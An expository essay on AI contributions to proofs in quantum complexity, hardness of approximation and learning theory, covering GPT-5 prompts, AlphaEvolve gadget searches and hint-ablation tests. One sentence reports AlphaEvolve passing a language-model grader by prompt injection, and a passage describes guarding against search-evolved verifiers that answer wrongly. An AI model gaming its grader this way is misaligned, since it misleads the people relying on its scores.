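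Aaronson (2008), in *On Perfect Completeness for QMA*, found an oracle that separates QMA from QMA₁, but this does not settle whether the classes differ without an oracle. Jeffery and Witteveen point out that the same oracle separates the two corresponding classes with classical witnesses, which are known to be equal without an oracle. A proof can get past this oracle result by using the internal details of the check. Grewal and Rudolph (2026), in *QMA has perfect completeness*, did this in September 2026 with an argument that a generative AI system had proposed. Liu and Vidick (2026), in *Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems*, published a different proof a day later.

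### The eigenvalue near 1

The 2025 proof makes Aaronson's 2008 argument quantitative. In the original version, the oracle rotates one qubit by a hidden angle θ, and Arthur has to decide whether θ is 0 (no) or between 1 and 2 radians (yes). A quantum computer can do this easily if it is allowed a small error.

Suppose Arthur calls the oracle T times and the witness has Q qubits. A matrix E(θ) with N = 2^Q rows and columns then determines his probability of accepting each witness. The matrix is Hermitian (the complex version of symmetric), so its eigenvalues are real. They lie between 0 and 1, and the largest, λ_max(θ), is the probability that Arthur accepts Merlin's best witness. Each entry of E(θ) is a trigonometric polynomial (a polynomial in cos θ and sin θ). Its degree is at most 2T, because each oracle call raises the degree of the amplitudes by at most one, and probabilities come from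 products of two amplitudes.

If completeness were perfect, λ_max would be at most 1/3 at θ = 0 and exactly 1 for every θ between 1 and 2. The eigenvalues of such a matrix can be written as analytic functions of θ, meaning that each function equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so some eigenvalue would also equal 1 at θ = 0, which contradicts soundness.

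This argument fails as soon as Arthur may reject with some tiny probability ε, because λ_max can then vary between 1 − ε and 1 without being constant anywhere. Aaronson and Witteveen needed to show that λ_max could not start small and then stay extremely close to 1 over a whole range of angles. Approximation theory has theorems of this kind for polynomials and for rational functions, which are ratios of two polynomials. But the largest eigenvalue is usually neither. Even for a real two-by-two matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b in the other two places, it is

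λ_max = (a + d)/2 + √((a − d)²/4 + b²),

and the square root puts it outside those theorems.

### The trace of the inverse

GPT-5 Thinking suggested replacing λ_max with the function

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁(θ)) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N(θ)).

Here I is the identity matrix, and the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 1 − ε contributes 1/ε to the trace. For example, eigenvalues of 0.3 and 0.999 contribute about 1.4 and 1,000. No term is negative, so the other terms cannot cancel a large one.

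The sum is also a rational function of the matrix entries. For the two-by-two matrix above, it is

(2 − a − d)/((1 − a)(1 − d) − b²),

with no square root. For an N-by-N matrix, the standard formula for the inverse gives a ratio whose denominator is the determinant of I − E(θ). A determinant adds up products of N entries, so the numerator and denominator have degree at most 2TN in cos θ and sin θ.

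To use this, let the "no" angles fill one interval and the "yes" angles another. On the "no" interval, every eigenvalue is at most 1/3, so the trace is at most 1.5N. On the "yes" interval, some eigenvalue is at least 1 − ε, so the trace is at least 1/ε. A rational function of degree D cannot be small throughout one interval and arbitrarily large throughout another. Its smallest size on the second is at most C^D times its largest size on the first, where C depends only on the intervals. Hence

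1/ε ≤ 1.5N · C^D,

with D at most proportional to TN. The number of calls T is polynomial in the input length and N can be exponential in it, so the right-hand side is at most doubly exponential. The error ε therefore cannot be smaller than doubly exponentially small.

The simplest example has no witness, so the matrix is one-by-one and its only entry is its eigenvalue. Arthur prepares a qubit in the state 0, applies the rotation and accepts if he measures 1. This gives E(θ) = sin²θ, and the trace is 1/cos²θ, which equals 1 at θ = 0. Between 1 and 2 radians, the trace goes to infinity at π/2 but is only about 3.43 at θ = 1, so the completeness error over the whole interval is 1/3.43, or about 0.29.

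Arthur can reduce the error by repeating the test k times on fresh qubits and accepting if any of them gives 1. The trace becomes 1/cos^(2k)θ, which is still 1 at θ = 0 and is at least 3.43^k on the "yes" interval. Ten repetitions raise this minimum to about 222,000 and reduce the error to about 4.5 in a million. Each repetition adds 2 to the degree and multiplies the trace at θ = 1 by 3.43. Other one-by-one checks may have a better factor, but none can gain more than a constant factor per degree, so a doubly exponentially small error would take exponentially many calls to the oracle. A witness avoids this limit by making the matrix larger. With 10 calls and a 20-qubit witness, the degree limit 2TN is about 21 million.

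The soundness limit is stricter because the trace of E(θ) itself is enough to prove it. The trace is at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most Nδ when the answer is no, where δ is the soundness error. Its degree is at most 2T, with no factor of N, because it adds N entries without multiplying them. The same kind of estimate then shows that δ can be at best exponentially small.

### Nine prompts

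Aaronson (2025) writes in his blog post *The QMA Singularity* that GPT-5 Thinking took five minutes to produce a first answer, which looked plausible but which he could tell was wrong. He explained the mistake, and after several more rounds he had the trace formula within half an hour. He and Witteveen could easily check without AI that it worked. He is "pretty sure" the two of them would have solved the problem on their own, given a week or two to try ideas and search the literature.

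Aaronson later published his nine prompts, which show how much he contributed to the exchange. He first asked about ordinary rational functions, then moved on to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix in the third prompt. The model's bounds did not depend on the size of the matrix. In the fifth prompt, he told the model that Jeffery and Witteveen's protocol contradicted its answer, because the protocol gets a doubly exponentially small error from a large matrix with low-degree entries. In the sixth, he added that if the size did not matter, Arthur could do without a witness, which was known to be impossible.

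When he asked for references, the model gave him results about low-degree rational functions. It did not produce a rational function that worked until his eighth prompt, in which he objected that the largest eigenvalue is not a low-degree rational function and asked what would give a bound for it. He then had to ask, in his ninth prompt, why the new expression should blow up at the point the model had chosen.

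By the eighth prompt, Aaronson had narrowed the problem to applying a known theorem about rational functions to an eigenvalue that was not a rational function. The model found the function that connects the two. Aaronson says he had not seen that a rational function of suitable degree could capture the needed information at all. Of the five stages of research, the model contributed only to developing the proof, where it supplied a single step. Aaronson and Witteveen asked the question, chose to make the 2008 argument quantitative and checked the result.

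Aaronson called it the first paper he had released in which a key technical step of the main proof came from AI. He had tried similar problems a year earlier with the reasoning models of that time and got much worse results. He thought that GPT-5 Thinking almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good, but that it could help people get unstuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing. The prompts show that such knowledge mattered, since someone who did not know Jeffery and Witteveen's protocol might well have accepted one of the earlier bounds.

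### Harris's determinant

Within about two days of the post, a reader named Phillip Harris asked in the comments whether the model had overcomplicated things and whether det(I − E(θ)) would do as well. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues instead of the sum of their inverses:

det(I − E(θ)) = (1 − λ₁(θ)) · … · (1 − λ_N(θ)).

If one eigenvalue is at least 1 − ε, one factor is at most ε and the others are at most 1, so the product is at most ε. At θ = 0, every factor is at least 2/3, so the product is at least (2/3)^N. The determinant is a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most 2TN, and a polynomial that is at most ε throughout an interval can only grow by a factor of C^(2TN) by the time it reaches a fixed point outside, for some constant C. This gives

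ε ≥ (2/3)^N / C^(2TN),

which is again a doubly exponential limit.

Aaronson replied that the determinant seemed to work and simplified the argument, subject to checking some details. The proof now needed only polynomials, so he and Witteveen could drop a theorem by Gonchar that the first version had used. He also expected the determinant to solve a problem their paper had left open, whether the "no" case could be the single angle θ = 0. The bound on rational functions cannot show this, because it requires both the "yes" and "no" cases to be intervals. For example, the degree-1 function Mθ is 0 at θ = 0 and at least M between 1 and 2, and M can be arbitrarily large. The determinant avoids this problem because it is large at θ = 0 and tiny on the "yes" interval, and a polynomial's degree limits how much larger it can be at that point than on the interval.

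Thomas Ahle, another commenter, defended the trace, arguing that it responds much more strongly to an eigenvalue close to 1. The determinant can be tiny even when no eigenvalue is near 1. With a 20-qubit witness and every eigenvalue equal to 1/3, it is about 10^(−184,645). This is not a problem here, because the limit that the theorem sets on ε is also doubly exponentially small.

Aaronson offered Harris co-authorship. Harris accepted and asked whether this meant GPT-5 would have been a co-author too. Later papers, including the one by Grewal and Rudolph, cite the result as the work of Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen.

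### Was the step already standard?

Several commenters objected that the model had only produced a textbook device. Sam Hopkins recognized the formula as a simple case of the Stieltjes transform, which researchers use to study the eigenvalues of random matrices. Sasho Nikolov pointed out that it is the barrier function of Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, who also used it to control how close the largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Tarun Kathuria thought it very likely that the approach was in the training data, and said he would count it against the model if it had not tried this approach first.

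They are probably right about where the step came from. Two literatures use the formula, one of them for almost exactly this task, so the episode is weak evidence that GPT-5 Thinking could invent a new technique. Aaronson acknowledged that the model might have seen the construction before. Kathuria's last point also has some merit, since the model produced the formula only after the eighth prompt. However, the early prompts asked about degrees of functions and did not mention needing a substitute for the eigenvalue.

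In an update on 29 September, Aaronson conceded that the function "should have" been obvious to him and Witteveen, and would have been if they had known more, read more or asked experts. But he replied that much of research consists of missing things that should have been obvious, so a tool that fills them in speeds up discovery. Showing that the function was well known does not refute this claim about the tool's usefulness. Nikolov's experience supports it, since the little success he had had with chatbots came in proofs that depended on a standard trick he did not know or had not thought of.

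The time the model saved is harder to establish. The week or two is Aaronson's own estimate, and a colleague who worked on random matrices might have suggested the formula in one conversation. Harris found something simpler within days, though he had already seen the trace formula.

The saving also depends on how quickly a researcher can recognize a bad answer. Hopkins reported that chatbots usually left him with arguments whose bugs took a long time to find. Aaronson had a known protocol that ruled out the wrong bounds, and the final formula was short enough to verify with a little linear algebra.

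## Program search for hardness proofs

In September 2025, the month of the QMA proof, three researchers at Google used a different method, AlphaEvolve, to obtain new theorems in complexity theory. In this system, a language model writes search programs and a computer scores what they find. The programs find one finite object, which people use in a proof they wrote themselves.

### How AlphaEvolve works

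A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for a change to the parent.
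3. It applies the change and runs the new program.
4. The scoring function grades the result, and promising programs go into the database.

The selection favors high scores but also keeps some variety, so the search does not settle on one idea too early. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional better ones. A bad suggestion does little harm because it gets a low score and the loop continues.

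Usually the user wants a mathematical object, such as a graph, and the evolved program is a procedure that searches for it. Each procedure gets a fixed amount of time, for example 1,000 seconds, and can start from the best object found so far. Early procedures tend to make large gains from a random start, while later ones make fine adjustments. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known object in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

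### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

The schoolbook method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiplications of entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can split each 4-by-4 matrix into four blocks and apply the method twice, using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme that uses 48.

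The count was new only for some number systems. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, an earlier AI system had already reached 47. AlphaEvolve's scheme works over the complex numbers, where, according to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had beaten 49 in 56 years. Other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

A scheme with r multiplications corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of r simple terms. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimizer that searches for such sums, reaching the final version after 15 changes. Since an approximate sum proves nothing, the scorer rounded every entry to a whole or half number to get an exact scheme.

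*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) then removed the complex numbers. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, multiplying U⁻¹AV by V⁻¹BW gives U⁻¹(AB)W, because V and V⁻¹ cancel. One scheme for multiplying A and B therefore gives a family of schemes with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found one in this family with only rational coefficients, which works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They also note that a similar result was announced before AlphaEvolve's, which weakens AlphaEvolve's claim to be first. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) also uses 48 multiplications and improves the accuracy.

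Applied recursively, the scheme multiplies n-by-n matrices in time proportional to about n^2.7925, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's. Methods with exponents below 2.38 have existed since 1990, so this did not change the best bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest power of n that describes the running time as n grows. AlphaEvolve's improvement to that bound dates from August 2026 and belongs with the later claims on matrix multiplication.

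### From a gadget to a theorem

One example is enough to prove an upper bound, such as a faster multiplication scheme, whereas a hardness result has to cover every algorithm. A search for examples can still help because hardness proofs often use reductions, and a reduction is itself a procedure that one can improve. Many reductions rely on a gadget, a small finite structure used to translate one problem into another.

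A standard gadget translates a 3-SAT clause, "x or y or z", into ten clauses with at most two variables each. It uses one auxiliary variable w:

- x, y, z, w
- not x or not y, not y or not z, not x or not z
- x or not w, y or not w, z or not w

If at least one of x, y and z is true, the best choice of w satisfies exactly seven of the ten. If all three are false, no choice satisfies more than six. Checking all 16 assignments confirms this.

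The reduction then replaces each clause of a formula with m clauses by its own copy of the gadget. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which barely more than 7/8 of the clauses can be. After the translation, the first kind allows 7m satisfied clauses, and the second allows barely more than 7 · (7/8)m + 6 · (1/8)m = 6.875m. An algorithm that always achieved a fixed fraction of the optimum greater than 6.875/7, or about 0.982, could tell the two apart, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP. The 16 checks therefore lead to a theorem about formulas of every size. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, call this step lifting. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem without changing the rest of the proof.

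### The MAX-k-CUT gadgets

MAX-k-CUT is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into k groups so that as many edges as possible are cut, or join different groups. A hardness of approximation result for it is a proof that even a nearly best division, one that cuts a given fraction of the maximum number of edges, is hard to find. This fraction is called the factor, and a lower factor makes the result stronger because it rules out more algorithms.

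Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, translate equations of the form "x + y + z leaves remainder i when divided by k" into graphs called gadgets. Each gadget has a node for each of x, y and z, and the group a node is in represents its value. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all such equations can hold at once from those in which barely more than 1/k of them can.

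For k = 3, remainder 0 is the easy case because the equation holds exactly when x, y and z are all equal or all different, regardless of which group is called 0, 1 or 2. AlphaEvolve quickly found a gadget with 9 nodes and 18 edges, all of which can be cut if the equation holds and at most 16 if it fails. For remainders 1 and 2, the names of the groups matter, so those gadgets share three extra nodes that fix the names. The best one found has 14 nodes and 53 edges, of which 48 can be cut if the equation holds and 46 if it fails.

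If the three kinds of equation are equally common, an average of (18 + 48 + 48)/3 = 38 edges are cut per equation when nearly all the equations hold. When only a third hold, two fewer edges are cut for each of the others, so the average falls to 36⅔. The ratio of the second average to the first is 55/57, or about 0.965.

This improves on the factors of 67/68 from 1996 and 32/33 from 2009, but it is weaker than the best known factor of 16/17, or about 0.941, which Austrin, O'Donnell, Tan and Wright proved in 2014. They constructed a special probabilistically checkable proof, a format in which one can test a proof by reading a few randomly chosen places. Nagda and colleagues know of no fundamental reason why gadgets could not beat 16/17.

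AlphaEvolve did set a record for k = 4, where the factor went from 85/86, or about 0.9883, to 0.987. The gadget has 19 nodes and up to 1,429 parallel copies of some edges. With the names of the groups rotated, it serves for all four remainders. If the equation holds, 49,535 of its 52,941 edges can be cut, and if it fails, at most 48,681. Placing the name-fixing nodes in an unintended way can raise the first number to 49,538, and the proof has to allow for that. The factor is therefore

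(49,538 + 3 · 48,681)/(4 · 49,535) ≈ 0.9871.

The two thresholds printed in the theorem are rounded and have a ratio of 0.988, so the 0.987 figure depends on the gadget's counts in the appendix. With either figure, a large gap remains between the hardness bounds and the best algorithms, which guarantee only 0.857 of the maximum for k = 4 and 0.836 for k = 3.

A later version of the paper adds a result on the metric traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of points when a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For this problem a larger hardness factor is a stronger result, and the paper raises it from 117/116 to 111/110. The best known algorithm guarantees a tour slightly less than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In the new gadget, a satisfied equation adds 10 to the tour's length and an unsatisfied one adds at least 11, compared with 13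 and 14 in the old gadget. This result took the most human work because the earlier proof analyzed the gadget together with everything around it. Nagda and colleagues first had to rewrite the proof so that it depended on the gadget only through a few well-defined numbers, which AlphaEvolve could then optimize.

### Checking the gadgets

To score a MAX-k-CUT gadget exactly, a program has to find its best cut. A program can assign 19 nodes to four groups in 4^19 ways, or about 275 billion. Even for three groups, a brute-force scorer slowed the search badly once gadgets reached 11 nodes.

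Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to speed up its own verifier. They started with a brute-force program and rewarded versions that could handle larger graphs in an average of one second, using test graphs from 20 random models. To prevent programs from becoming fast by giving wrong answers, they required each new version to reproduce the known scores of the test graphs and used a separate language model to check whether its code was correct. Either test alone let incorrect verifiers through, but human inspection suggested that the two together were enough. For graphs too large for brute force, the "known" scores came from earlier fast versions that had passed both tests.

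The final verifiers were about 10,000 times faster. The four-group verifier used branch and bound, which abandons a partial division once it cannot lead to a better cut than the best found so far. The three-group verifier used an optimized numerical library for most of the work.

The theorems do not depend on any of this code, because Nagda and colleagues rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm. A mistake in a fast verifier could have made the search miss a better gadget, but it could not have made a theorem false. Readers still have to trust the brute-force program and the written proof that turns a gadget into a theorem. Anyone can recompute the MAX-4-CUT counts, since the paper lists every edge. As of its March 2026 version, the paper does not report an independent check of the complete proofs, so the new hardness factors are still claims.

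### Certifying random graphs

The paper's second result is about typical graphs rather than worst cases. An algorithm receives a random graph in which every node has d edges, and it must certify an upper bound on the fraction of edges that any division of the nodes into two groups can cut. It may never certify a false bound, and it must succeed on almost all such graphs. The question is how low a bound an efficient algorithm can certify, both for this fraction and for the size of the largest independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them.

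The standard certificates use the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are connected. In a Ramanujan graph, every eigenvalue except the largest, which is d, lies between −2√(d − 1) and 2√(d − 1). Random graphs almost satisfy this condition. A certificate that uses only this condition cannot distinguish a random graph from a Ramanujan graph with an unusually large cut, so it cannot certify any bound below the size of that cut. Kunisky and Yu conjectured that no other efficient method can do better. If they are right, a single Ramanujan graph with a large cut limits what efficient algorithms can certify about random graphs of every size.

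AlphaEvolve searched for such extreme graphs. Its best one for cuts with d = 4 has 124 nodes and 248 edges, and dividing the nodes into two groups can cut 226 of the edges, or 91.1%. Kunisky and Yu's best graph reached 87.5%. Their graphs had at most about a dozen nodes, while AlphaEvolve's had up to 163. Scoring took little computation because the evolved program returned each graph together with a large cut or independent set, so the scorer only had to compute eigenvalues and check the cut or set, not find the best one.

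The researchers also improved the algorithms without AI, after a discussion with Sidhanth Mohanty. For their certificate, they consider all the ways a cut could look within a few steps of a node and use linear programming to find the largest cut consistent with the eigenvalues. The table shows the upper bounds from the algorithms and the lower bounds, which assume Kunisky and Yu's conjecture.

| Fraction to certify | Earlier lower bound | New lower bound | New upper bound | Earlier upper bound |
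|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, d = 3 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| Cut, d = 4 | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Independent set, d = 3 | 0.458 | 0.472 | 0.476 | 0.485 |
| Independent set, d = 4 | 0.428 | 0.454 | 0.457 | 0.464 |

In the last three rows, the remaining gap is at most about 0.005. For cuts with d = 3, AlphaEvolve only recovered the known graph bound. The only error the paper acknowledges was in the part done by people, a mistake that Uri Feige found in an earlier version of the appendix on the upper bounds.

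### Five ways to get a proof

In September 2025, Nagda and colleagues distinguished two ways of using AI in mathematical research. The later version of the paper has five scenarios:

1. A language model summarizes the literature, plans the research, or writes part or all of a proof.
2. A tool such as AlphaEvolve finds better elements for a proof, such as gadgets or graphs.
3. Custom code without AI finds them.
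4. People find them by hand.
5. Some combination of these produces the result.

Scenarios 3 and 4 involve no AI, but they are needed to judge whether AI made a difference. Nagda and colleagues classify their work as AI combined with significant human effort. People asked the questions, chose the reductions and wrote the surrounding proofs, while AlphaEvolve found the finite objects and sped up the checking.

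The researchers also tried some alternatives. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Ultra could not even reproduce a published gadget for MAX-CUT. A known method finds optimal gadgets by linear programming, but for MAX-3-CUT the linear program would have size about 3^729. A standard solver took ten hours on a version that fixed the number of nodes and dropped almost all of the difficult constraints.

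Nagda and colleagues conclude that AI currently seems to be the only known way to get these results. However, they mostly compare AlphaEvolve's specialized search code with general-purpose solvers, and they concede that an expert could conceivably have written similar code. They expect more proofs that AI finds first without clear evidence that AI was necessary. They also suggest judging such results by how long they last, since people have quickly matched or improved some of them without AI.

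### What the method needs

AlphaEvolve needs a finite object to search for and a score that a computer can calculate exactly and with little computation. If the scoring method has flaws, the search may exploit them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a logic puzzle for which a language model checked the answers, and AlphaEvolve found a "solution" that worked by prompt injection, text that manipulates the model reading it.

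The score should also show how close a failed attempt came. Nagda and colleagues say that designing this score takes the most creativity and expertise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, similarly reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

Ramsey numbers fit these requirements well. R(s, t) is the smallest n such that every graph with n nodes contains either s nodes that are all connected to each other or t nodes with no edges between them. A single graph that contains neither proves a lower bound. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) improved nine such bounds in a follow-up with the same main title, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. For example, they raised the bound for R(4, 19) from 213 to 219. Earlier records had mostly come from separate search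 programs that each worked for a handful of cases.

Program search can still fail when the object is finite and a computer can check it easily and exactly. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. The smallest multiple of four for which no Hadamard matrix is known is 668. A computer can quickly check a candidate of this size by testing about 223,000 pairs of rows, but AlphaEvolve did not find a valid matrix. It also failed to reproduce the known matrix of size 428, although the construction is public.

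Many theoretical questions cannot be settled by finding a single example. A search can find a better gadget but cannot show that no better one exists, just as the 48-multiplication scheme does not show that 47 is impossible. The convergence of Nesterov's method is a claim about every smooth convex function, so no single example could prove it. Separating P from NP would require an argument about every algorithm, and no known gadget would supply one. One could search for the proof itself, since a Lean proof is a finite object that the kernel checks exactly. But the kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so the search cannot learn from it how close a failed attempt came.

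## Open questions in learning theory

Most theorems in learning theory cover every possible source of data, so program search is of limited use for proving them. Since December 2025, researchers have instead asked language models for complete arguments, using anywhere from one prompt to more than a hundred.

### Samples, error and sample complexity

A learner is an algorithm that receives n examples from an unknown distribution and returns a rule for predicting new ones. Its error is the probability that the rule gets a new example wrong or, when the rule predicts a number or a probability, an average penalty. The error depends on the random examples, so theorists study either the expected error, which is the average over all samples of size n, or a bound on the error that holds with high probability.

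Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to guarantee a given error. If the expected error after n examples is at most 5/n, for instance, 500 examples guarantee an expected error of at most 1%. Sample complexity also matters in attempts to prove guarantees for trained AI systems and in quantum computing, where the samples in a problem called shadow tomography are copies of an unknown state.

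### Does more data always help?

Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked in *Open Problem*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), whether one more example always improves a learner's expected error. They focused on empirical risk minimization (choosing the rule with the smallest error on the sample) and gave two cases where the error always improves and two where it doesn't.

A learner's expected error can rise with more data. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the learner predicts the side it has seen more often, choosing tails if there is a tie. After one toss, its expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. After two tosses, it predicts heads only if both were heads, which has probability 0.36, so its expected error rises to 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.528. Breaking ties at random would remove this particular rise.

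Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) answered part of the question without AI. *Monotone Learning* shows how to convert learners into ones whose expected error never rises with more data. This does not settle which standard methods already have that property. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, asked whether maximum likelihood does. This century-old method chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. They assumed the model is well-specified, meaning that the true distribution belongs to the family being fitted.

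In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) proved that the error always falls for several such families. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, the KL divergence is the average extra penalty for predicting with the fitted distribution instead of the true one.

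The expected error is easy to calculate for a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 1 and unknown mean. The estimate is the mean of the n samples, and the divergence is half its squared distance from the true mean, so the expected error is 1/(2n).

The case where the mean is zero and the variance v is unknown had been open. The estimate v̂ is the average of the squared observations, and the divergence is ½(ln(v̂/v) + v/v̂ − 1). With one or two observations, v̂ is close to zero often enough to make the average of v/v̂ infinite. For n above 2, the theorem gives the expected error exactly,

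E_n = ½(ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) + 2/(n − 2)),

and states that it strictly decreases as n grows. Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The formula gives about 0.816 for three observations, 0.365 for four and 0.227 for five.

The decrease is not obvious because the two parts of the error move in opposite directions. The average of ln(v̂/v) is negative and rises toward zero, while the average of v/v̂ − 1 falls. To compare them, the proof replaces n by a real number x and differentiates 2E_x, which gives

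½ψ₁(x/2) − 1/x − 2/(x − 2)²,

where ψ₁(t) is the sum of 1/(t + k)² over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For t above 1, each term is less than 1/(t + k − 1) − 1/(t + k), and these differences add up to 1/(t − 1). So ½ψ₁(x/2) is less than 1/(x − 2), and the whole derivative is less than −4/(x(x − 2)²), which is negative.

The same method works for Gaussians in any number of dimensions, with known or unknown mean, and for gamma distributions with known shape. Sellke and Yin also proved a stronger property, complete monotonicity, which implies that each new example helps less than the one before. They used an old convexity argument for the divergence with its two arguments swapped. That argument covers a much wider range of families, and they suspect others had noticed this before.

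### What GPT-5.2 contributed

An unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro with longer thinking time produced the first proof. Sellke and Yin asked it about the one-dimensional variance problem, and it returned a correct proof for every dimension. They put that proof in the prompt of the released GPT-5.2 Pro, which extended the results whenever they asked whether an extension was possible. The unreleased model also produced the result on complete monotonicity in one dimension, which nobody had asked for.

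Sellke and Yin then tested the released model without the earlier proof. It proved the multidimensional theorem on its first attempt and, when asked three short follow-up questions such as "what about reverse KL?", reproduced the other core results except complete monotonicity. They say they did not retry or reword any of these prompts. The model had no proof outline to work from, unlike GPT-5 Pro in the Nesterov case, where Ryu steered it for twelve hours.

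The human contributions were choosing the problem, asking the follow-up questions, checking the proofs and editing the text. Sellke and Yin found one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality in a bound on ψ₁, which did not affect the later steps. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) adds that outside experts validated the proof, but does not name them. It also credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the solution and does not mention the unreleased version.

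The one-dimensional proof is short enough to check by hand, so there is little reason to doubt it. The problem's difficulty is harder to judge. The argument combines textbook formulas with a simple estimate, and the question may have stayed open partly because few people had worked on it.

### Why three learners may be enough

A person found the proof first in the next case, which concerns PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, where every example has a yes-or-no label. In the realizable version, some rule in a known class labels every example correctly. The VC dimension d measures how rich the class is by the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

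A consistent learner returns a rule in the class that fits all its examples. With n examples and a class of VC dimension d, some consistent learners have an error of order (d/n)·log(n/d), although the best possible order is d/n. Hanneke's 2016 learner was the first to reach that order with high probability, but it is complicated. In 2024, a group that included Nikita Zhivotovskiy conjectured that a much simpler method is just as good. It splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains a consistent learner on each, and takes a majority vote. The group proved that the method's expected error is optimal and that its high-probability bound is nearly optimal.

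The vote helps because it is wrong only where at least two learners are wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely points whose correct label is always "no", and the class contains every rule that says "yes" on at most ten of them. A sample of 4,600 examples leaves about ten points unseen, and a consistent learner may get all ten wrong, for an error of 1%. A second learner with its own 4,600 examples has only about a 1% chance of not having seen any given one of those ten points, so the points both learners get wrong are expected to make up about 0.01% of the distribution.

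The same calculation removes the logarithm. With K points and m examples per learner, the expected overlap is at most about (d/K)·e^(−m/K), which is at most d/(e·m) for any K.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. For every class of VC dimension d, every distribution and every choice of consistent learner, the vote's error is at most

10⁷(d + log(1/δ))/n

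with probability at least 1 − δ. This matches the known lower bound except for the constant. The constant is so large that, for d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound only drops below 1 after about 146 million examples, so the theorem is about the rate and not about practical sample sizes.

To get a high-probability bound, the proof estimates high powers of the overlap between two error sets. If one draws q new test points, the qth power of the overlap is the probability that all q fall in both sets. The two learners use independent blocks, so averaging over the blocks gives

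E[overlap^q] = E[p(X₁, …, X_q)²],

where p is the probability that a single learner gets all q test points wrong. The proof then writes p as a product of conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance of an error on one test point given errors on all the earlier ones. A lemma shows that these are rarely large, even when the earlier errors were very unlikely. Applying it once per test point bounds the average by (C(d + q)/m)^q for a constant C, and choosing q close to log(1/δ) gives the theorem.

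### Removing the hints

Divit Rawal found the first proof, and AI models later helped shorten it. His proof grouped the conditional probabilities by size, with each group spanning a factor of two, and summed the contributions of all the combinations. GPT-5.5 Pro then checked calculations and looked for local simplifications, but the proof remained much longer than the published one.

On 8 June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the problem statement alone. Neither produced a complete proof. They also wrote a prompt that added a short list of hints from the existing proof, and removed hints repeatedly, testing each time whether GPT-5.5 Pro could still recover the main steps in some runs. Three key hints remained in the final prompt:

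- reduce the problem to bounding powers of the overlap between two learners' error sets
- use the identity that turns this into an average of p²
- study the probability of an error on one test point given errors on the earlier ones

With this prompt, the model sometimes produced a version of the published argument. One run led to the single recursion that replaced Rawal's sum over combinations, and the two researchers then simplified, checked and wrote the final proof. The model therefore found a shorter argument for the last part, which went beyond what it had been told.

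These tests suggest that the main insight was choosing what to study. Once the model had the right quantity and way to break it up, it could sometimes supply the lemma and the recursion. Part of that insight was already published, because the identity for p² extends a counting argument from the 2024 paper.

The tests are too small to support much more. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy call the first one informal and do not give the number of runs or the success rate for any prompt. Removing hints in another order might have left a different list, and people who already know a proof choose hints that fit it. Two models' failure on one day also does not show that they would fail with more attempts.

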